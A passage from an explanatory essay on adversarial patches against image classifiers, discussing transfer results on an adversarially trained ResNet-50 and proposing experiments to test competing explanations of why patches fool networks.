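Pintor and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Their patches reduced its accuracy by about a quarter, compared with 27% for MobileNet and 41% for Inception v3, neither of which was adversarially trained. The patches almost never produced their target label on the ResNet-50, but they rarely did so on MobileNet either. The benefit of adversarial training looks modest at best. Pintor and colleagues designed the patches on other networks, so the result doesn't show how well the ResNet-50 would resist a patch made specifically for it.

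### Experiments that would separate the explanations

An especially informative test would be to design patches directly against an adversarially trained network, then ask people who don't know the target what the patches look like, without offering labels. If the patches work and people name the target, that would strongly support the exaggerated-feature account. If the patches mostly fail, ordinary patches probably depend on brittle patterns. If the patches work but people can't recognise the target, that would count against both accounts and make interference or artefacts more likely.

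Researchers could test the one-label explanation by training two copies of a network on the same photographs, one with a single label per picture and the other with every object labelled, and designing new patches for each. If the explanation is right, the second network will keep reporting the banana. If the sticker also raises the toaster score much less in the second network than in the first, one-label training has a larger role than the arithmetic above allows.

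Firestone's distinction suggests changing training differently, by adding many ordinary stickers, drawings and toys that are labeled as such. The test would again need new patches, since an old one might fail after any retraining. A retrained classifier that classified a new patch as a sticker would have learned something close to the distinction people make. If attackers could easily find a patch that it classified as a real toaster, then the lack of such labels was not the main problem.

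Researchers could also adapt the retraining experiment to visible patches. They would fit a different patch to each photograph, discard every patch whose target people can guess, relabel the remaining photographs with their patches' targets and train a new network on them. Good accuracy on ordinary photographs would be direct evidence that visible patches can carry useful patterns that people don't recognise.

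No single explanation has to cover every case. The word "iPod" on an apple is a useful cue that people can read, so theories about unrecognisable patterns don't help explain it. The exaggerated-feature account fits the corner patch that seems to contain a reef fish, but not the owl that produces "loggerhead". The patches that made DETR miss distant objects did so by attracting attention, so the way the network moves information may explain them better than any resemblance to a category.
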